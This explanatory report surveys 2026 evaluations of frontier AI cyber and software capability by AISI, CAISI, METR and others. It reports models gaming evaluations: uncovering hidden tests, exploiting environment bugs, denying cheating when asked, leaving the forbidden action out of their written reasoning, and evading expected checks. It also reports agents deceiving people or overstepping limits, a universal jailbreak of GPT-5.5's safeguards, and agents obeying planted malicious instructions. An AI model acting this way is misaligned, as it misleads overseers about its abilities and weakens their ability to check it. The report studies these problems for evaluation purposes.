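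The best outside evidence on that claim comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which assesses finding flaws and exploiting them separately. On exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and placed the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch was much more cautious about the model's ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

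A British government trial also suggests that the choice of model matters less for finding flaws than Anthropic's announcement implied. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that government teams used AI models to scan public code from nine organisations for a month. They made 407 findings, some critical, for £13,000 in tokens. The teams concluded that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well if people organise the work properly. They based this on practical use, not a controlled comparison, but it fits Epoch's reading of the evidence.

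AISI's results also undermined Anthropic's estimate of its lead. According to Axios, Anthropic had expected no other company to release a model with similar cyber capabilities for six to 18 months. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and a week later AISI reported roughly equal results for the two models.

The comparison was with the early checkpoint, though. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend (90% interval: one to five months) and the April version of Mythos Preview seven months ahead (three to 13 months). The intervals overlap, but the April version was probably better at writing exploits. OpenAI's own tests support this. GPT-5.5 found promising flaws in well-defended software during campaigns lasting several days but did not independently produce a complete working exploit against a real target. Anthropic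 reported several such exploits from Mythos Preview.

On other tests the two models were close. On Irregular's benchmark of long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26%, according to OpenAI, and Mythos Preview had 29.2%, a figure that Epoch AI took from Anthropic and confirmed was comparable. XBOW, a private security firm that tested both models, found Mythos Preview more precise at detecting vulnerabilities. But it advised that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money, as The Decoder reports. Anthropic therefore seems to have had a lead of some months in one important skill, but much less of a lead in the wider ability to carry out an attack. Defenders could not safely assume they had six months before a rival caught up.

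CAISI, the American centre, was less impressed by GPT-5.5 than AISI was. Its experts tested the model by hand and saw only a marginal increase in cyber capability over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, although GPT-5.5 beat previous GPT models on CAISI's benchmarks. GPT-5.3-Codex never reached the end of AISI's range. Manual testing may miss an improvement that is mainly greater persistence on long tasks, and OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's higher pass rate on its own ranges to persistence.

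### Weak defences and rising scores

The ranges are easier than many real networks. They have no active defenders and lack defensive tools that companies often use, and a model is not penalized for setting off a security alert. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It has since built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

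Other limits make the results underestimate the models' abilities. Both models were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have produced more completions. The early checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower is also weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first.

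In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating could make a model look more capable than it is, but without corrected figures for the spring tests, it is hard to judge how much it affected their results.

The results also measure the model's ability, not what an ordinary user could do with it. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer cyber requests, as well as one representative of the public release. In a separate test of the safeguards, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way round them that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. AISI's tests therefore do not show how much of the model's hacking ability a determined member of the public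 could use.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI uses its separate tasks to estimate cyber time horizons, much as METR does for software. It usually quotes the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI has human experts' timings for a little over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare older and newer models.

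In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the newer rate, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year rather than 2.8-fold. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. AISI does not know whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a still faster trend, and its tasks can no longer show which. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Because the models almost never fail the longest tasks, AISI has little evidence of where their success rate would start to drop, so the upper end of the estimate is mostly guesswork. Without the token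 limit, the success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

AISI calculated a similar rate from METR's results for software tasks, with the 80% horizon doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if METR's measurement of Mythos Preview is included. METR's original estimate was much slower, at about seven months. The agreement between the two trends makes it less likely that either is a quirk of one organisation's tasks. But the results are not fully independent, because the two sets of models overlap and METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks.

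Both rates also depend on how much computation each evaluator allows. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens holds back the newest models most and probably makes progress look slower than it is. A well-funded attacker would not face that limit.

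## GPT-5.6 Sol: a result that depended on how cheating was counted

By spring 2026, METR's software tasks, like AISI's hacking tasks, included too few that were hard enough to show where the newest models start to fail. Cheating made the problem much worse in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

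### What METR tested

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable of three models that OpenAI released together on 9 July 2026. METR had published its evaluation on 26 June, after OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approved the text. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR study of risks inside AI companies.

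METR ran Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, its current suite of 228 software tasks. It defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment, or by using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, for instance, Sol uncovered hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, though it did not publish the rate. It cautioned that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

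### Three estimates from the same runs

| How METR counts a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (dropped from the data) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

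The horizon is the point where METR's fitted curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on well over half of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond all the tasks in the suite, and METR can find it only by extending the curve. METR says no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times as long as any task the model attempted.

A made-up example shows how much a few runs can change the result. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that take a person one hour and four that take 16 hours. The model tries each task once, and all tasks have equal weight. It solves 36 of the short tasks, or 90%. Of the four long tasks, it solves one without cheating, fails one and cheats on two. Its success rate on the long tasks is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are dropped, and 75% if cheating counts as success.

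METR's formula for the curve can be rewritten in terms of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*):

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta(\ln h - \ln t)$$

With only two task lengths, the best-fitting curve passes exactly through both success rates. The odds are 9 to 1 on the one-hour tasks. Writing *o* for the odds on the 16-hour tasks, the two conditions give

$$h = 16^{\,\ln 9/(\ln 9 - \ln o)}$$

| Cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | Odds *o* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
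|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 1 of 4 | 1/3 | 6.3 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Dropped | 1 of 2 | 1 | 16 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Count as successes | 3 of 4 | 3 | 256 hours | 7.7 hours |

How two of the 44 runs are counted changes the 50% horizon by a factor of 40. In the last row, the odds fall only from 9:1 to 3:1 as the tasks become 16 times longer. At that rate, the odds would be even when the tasks are another 16 times longer, which puts the 50% horizon at 256 hours. The 80% horizon changes by a factor of only four because it stays within the range of task lengths that the model attempted.

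The example also shows why dropping the cheating runs makes the estimate so uncertain. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws new samples at random from its own data, fits the curve to each one and sees how much the answer varies. Without the two cheating runs, the example has only one success and one failure on long tasks. A new sample of two has a one in four chance of containing the success twice, in which case the model appears to do better on long tasks than on short ones and the horizon has no upper limit. If the sample contains the failure twice, the horizon falls to about one hour. METR had more data than this, but dropping Sol's cheating runs left it with no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

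### Why no scoring rule solves the problem

When the model cheats, the run does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Evaluators who count the run as a failure assume that it couldn't have, while those who count it as a success treat finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work.

Dropping the run is fair only if models cheat equally often on tasks they could solve and tasks they couldn't. They probably cheat more when they are stuck. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found that Sol's cheating was particularly pronounced on an impossible task. If that pattern also holds in METR's suite, dropping the cheating runs mostly removes runs that would have failed, and 71 hours is too high.

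The 11.3-hour estimate is therefore the easiest of the three to defend. It would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is below Claude Mythos Preview. But it isn't a strict lower limit, because any cheating METR's reviewers missed counted as success.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors at software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so its judgement is closer to a review of OpenAI's evidence than to an independent measurement.

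### OpenAI's ratings and scores

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. OpenAI treated Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement, the category that covers AI research. METR concluded that Sol did not reach Critical in self-improvement, which does not confirm that it was below High.

OpenAI's main evidence was its own set of research tasks. An index that combines them rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch page for the three models. On bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, Sol scored 68.3%, up from 50%. On a task to speed up the training of a small language model, Sol reduced the training time by 9.7%, compared with 72.4% for the best human solution. That result is good evidence that Sol was not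 ready to replace researchers, although it covers only one narrow kind of research.

Sol's scores on ordinary programming benchmarks also fit METR's view that it was not far ahead of other models. It scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 85.6% for GPT-5.5. It scored 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, well below the 80.3% that OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

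Cheating can inflate these scores too, but it can't change them nearly as much as it changed METR's estimates, because a benchmark score is an average over the tasks in the test and involves no extrapolation beyond them. If a model cheated in 12% of its runs and all of these runs counted as successes, its score would be at most 12 percentage points too high. An error of that size would still matter for close comparisons, such as Sol's 3.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench.

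OpenAI screened some of its tests for cheating. In ExploitGym, a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and a run succeeds only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw. In PostTrainBench Lite, a model must improve a smaller language model, and runs that the judge classifies as cheating score zero. The system card describes no comparable check for OpenAI's set of 63 hacking puzzles, on which Sol scored 96.7%. The puzzles were publicly available, so a model with internet access might have been able to look up solutions.

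Whether a developer should worry more about missed cheating or strict scoring depends on the claim it wants to support. Missed cheating makes a model look too capable, so it cannot wrongly suggest that the model is below a threshold. Scoring every cheating run as zero can wrongly suggest this, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Sol's 50.3% on PostTrainBench Lite and METR's figure of 11.3 hours could both understate its ability for this reason.

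Time limits affected one of OpenAI's comparisons more clearly than cheating did. The launch page's table lists ExploitGym scores of 33.7% for Sol and 15.1% for GPT-5.5. But Sol had six hours per task, while GPT-5.5, according to the page's text, had two. With a two-hour limit, Sol scored 24.9%.

Outside evaluators had better evidence about Sol's hacking ability than METR had about its software skills. AISI found that Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same report. The security firm Irregular found a smaller difference and judged Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. Sol succeeded 28% of the time on Irregular's long attack scenarios, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Both results support a High cybersecurity rating for Sol, since OpenAI had already given GPT-5.5 that rating.

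### Cheating across frontier models

Other models have also tried to cheat. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined for cheating had attempted it, although none of the prompts asked for it. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task to reach its goal. It used a language model to read the record of each run, including the reasoning, and flag violations. AISI treats these rates as minimums because the language model may have missed some violations.

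The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter more. The order of the models is also uncertain. OpenAI's system card, published earlier the same month, gives AISI's figures as 12% for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5, the reverse of their order in the table. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which might explain the difference. If each model had about 475 runs, the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 in the table would also be well within random variation. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview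 would probably be real.

Sol's cheating rate was thus fairly ordinary on AISI's tasks, although METR found it exceptional on METR's own tasks. The difference might come from the tasks or the prompts. But even a low rate can distort a time horizon estimate. In the made-up example above, the model cheated in fewer than 5% of its runs, which was enough because it cheated on two long tasks.

AISI's own capability results are probably less affected. Its staff read the records of runs by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has counted towards a published result. This makes it less likely that cheating inflated its spring results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, though staff may have missed some.

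Better detection will be difficult. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Sol's written reasoning also contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, The Decoder reports. On a separate AISI test that encourages models to aim for impossibly good results, Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected.

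If later models cheat less in tests, evaluators will have to work out whether the models are behaving better or hiding their cheating better. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a similar ambiguity. Sol mentioned that it was being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised the tests less often, or recognised them without writing this down.

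### The limits of METR's task suite

Before it tested Sol, METR knew that its suite was running out of difficult tasks. When it published *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, METR warned that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks, even though the new 228-task version included 31 that take eight hours or longer, up from 14.

The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Its analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of this size tend to raise the horizons of the best models, because METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that appear longest. One rough correction lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

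The scoring of cheating had already affected one result in April. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. Smith's article is AI-generated and wrongly describes the time horizon as the length of time a model can work alone, so these figures are less certain than those for Sol. If they are right, GPT-5.4 ranked above Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, only when cheating counted as success. Counting cheating as success multiplied GPT-5.4's horizon by 2.3, and Sol's by at least 24 less than three months later. A much larger gap would be expected once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, although Sol may also have cheated more.

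In May METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. METR said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but it stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours. The suite had too few long tasks to show how much further the model's ability extended, so the problem in this case was the range of tasks rather than cheating.

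The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* had raised the same objection to the result for Opus 4.6. It argued that the data could not rule out that the model was as much as a year ahead of METR's trend, and that METR's graph hid this by cutting off the top of the interval. The lack of long tasks makes such intervals lopsided, because a model's results on shorter tasks limit how low its horizon can be, but little in the data limits how high.

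Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model in the series, went further beyond the suite's range. In its predeployment evaluation, published on 9 June, METR (2026) did not attempt a full time-horizon measurement. Instead, it tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR could not set an upper limit on its capabilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

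METR saw Mythos 5 sometimes misunderstand subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research problem, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged from these observations, the general trend and a little extra evidence from Anthropic that the model was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

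The observed weaknesses are evidence for that conclusion, but the trend is much weaker evidence, for both Mythos 5 and Sol, because a capability test is most needed when a model departs from the trend. An evaluator that relies on the trend when its tasks become too easy could mistake an unusually large advance for a normal one.

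## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

METR needed access from OpenAI to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to approve the text METR published. Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, and the American and British institutes tested several of them. CAISI compared its results with a Chinese developer's claims in two cases, and both times it found the model weaker than the developer had suggested.

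### What open weights change

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of the Beijing company's model and ran them on its own cloud servers. Z.ai could not refuse the test or supply a different version. Any other laboratory can download the same weights and repeat the work, so there is much less doubt than there was with o3 about whether two testers had the same model. Small differences can remain. For instance, CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers.

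An evaluator who works without the developer may make a model look weak by setting it up badly. CAISI therefore used Z.ai's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's own benchmark results. It also used Z.ai's mathematics prompt, without which the mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower.

Open weights also let testers retrain a model or remove its refusals, as an attacker might. The institutes have made little use of this. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, and AISI did not specially tune the open models it tested.

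These tests usually come after a model's release, which is their main disadvantage. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw those copies, improve their safeguards or ban abusive users.

### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every test of ability. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

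The differences in security were much larger. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

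CAISI's summary compares DeepSeek's models with American ones and gives none of DeepSeek's own scores, so it does not show whether DeepSeek had exaggerated.

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, which is consistent with that judgment. But on CVE-Bench, the other hacking benchmark, the score rose from 36.7% to 50.5%, a larger gain than "modest" suggests, which closed nearly half of V3.1's gap to GPT-5.

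### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI compared its own results directly with the developer's when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's figures suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference (points) |
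|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

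V4 Pro matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the first six benchmarks but was far behind on the last three. The three mathematics tests are so easy that they do not distinguish the models. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and the ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used are not public, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. V4 Pro may have done worse on these two tests because they are harder or because DeepSeek had tuned it to well-known tests, and the scores alone do not show which.

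To combine the results, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. Unlike METR, CAISI estimates a task's difficulty from which models solve it. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

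CAISI's weighting also affects the estimated lag. It gives five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. A suite with more mathematics and fewer puzzles would have shown a smaller lag. I think eight months is still a better estimate than two, because harder, unpublished tests reveal more about the limits of a model's ability, but both estimates depend on the choice and weighting of tests as well as on the model.

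Z.ai made a similar claim in June 2026, when it placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. On the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, compared with 87.1% for Opus 4.8. CAISI rated the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for hacking, where CAISI rated the model level with the four-month-old Opus 4.6.

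### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which compares the model with its rivals and cites no claims by Moonshot about K3's hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, coding benchmarks suggested that K3 could come closer to the leading models.

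The institutes ran only a few tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. In one, K3 attacked The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, ten times under the usual token limit. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models had done so in six or seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps completed is more informative. But the steps vary in difficulty, so reaching step 17 does not mean that K3 did half the work. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

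The other test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flaw and must build the most powerful attack it can, earning credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In CAISI's earlier report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. GLM-5.2's score changed between the two reports without explanation, so comparisons between them could be off by a few points.

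Partial credit makes K3 look closer to its rivals than it was. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals do not explain its failure to achieve code execution.

K3 therefore performed far below the leading models, but it was not far behind them in time. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had averaged 16 steps on the same range and never finished it.

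### How many months behind

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag in the same way, by finding the earlier closed model (one whose weights are private) that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 separate hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and also ran the models on its cyber ranges. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

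| Open-weight model | Tester and subject | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
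| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag excludes V4 Pro's least favourable result. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even at release, so its lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI gives its cyber ranges less weight than the separate tasks because it has fewer of them. However, only 8 of the 70 separate tasks are at expert level, so they provide less evidence about the most dangerous abilities.

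The narrowing is also less certain than it looks from the two ranges of months, because it is based on two models from 2026 and on internal tests from 2025 whose details AISI has not published. Both 2026 models matched closed models that predate the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. If open models take longer to match those two, the lag will grow again.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards because it considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back from August, GLM-5.3 roughly matches the closed models of January or February,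 before Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's researchers saw a smaller gap. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and had justified restricting Mythos Preview partly by predicting that such abilities would spread.

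A lag measured in months also doesn't account for cost. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if V4 Pro sometimes gets past the difficult steps by luck, but not if it always gets stuck in the same place.

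### The government's interest in the result

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When it published the DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader could reasonably suspect that CAISI would not have published a result that embarrassed American companies. China's state-run press also has an interest in the comparison, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent. Chinese models could score that close to American ones on easy benchmarks and still be many months behind.

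CAISI's published methods address part of the objection. It chose its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, described its settings and budgets, and used several public tests that anyone with the weights can rerun. It has also published results that favour Chinese companies. V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 finding on cost. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

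The best evidence that CAISI's results are sound comes from other testers. Britain's AISI used its own tasks and, like CAISI, found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The British government is an American ally and works closely with CAISI, but it has less reason to promote American products. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that the model still trailed the leading ones. Irregular is not neutral either, because it sells its services to American developers.

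Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, however, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The institutes' tests concentrated on carrying out attacks, so the findings are compatible, and they show that the size of the lag depends on which skill a tester chooses.

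The objection is still partly valid, for three reasons. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which provided some of the strongest evidence against both DeepSeek's and Z.ai's claims. Public tests support CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8, but not necessarily its estimate of the gap. And a tester that chooses benchmarks in advance can still pick ones on which it expects Chinese models to do badly.

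CAISI also decides which questions to ask and how to describe the answers. It measures how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, but it has not described a similar test for the US government's positions.

Finally, the American models may have had an advantage in the tests. Their developers gave the institutes versions with some safeguards disabled, while the Chinese models ran without comparable help from their makers. AISI acknowledges its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly. A fixed token limit may add to the underestimate for models that need more tokens to reach the same result. Both errors would make the lag look longer than it is, even if the testers were impartial.

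## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of the two capability thresholds in its safety framework. Astra was the first model to receive that rating from OpenAI. Outside tests mostly supported OpenAI's assessment, whereas CAISI had found Chinese models weaker than their developers suggested. The security firm Irregular measured a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, and in December AISI reported that Astra had broken into the hardest simulated network the institute had built. Parts of OpenAI's definition of Critical remain poorly tested, especially the requirement that a model can defeat many well-protected systems.

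### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that would be useful in a real operation.

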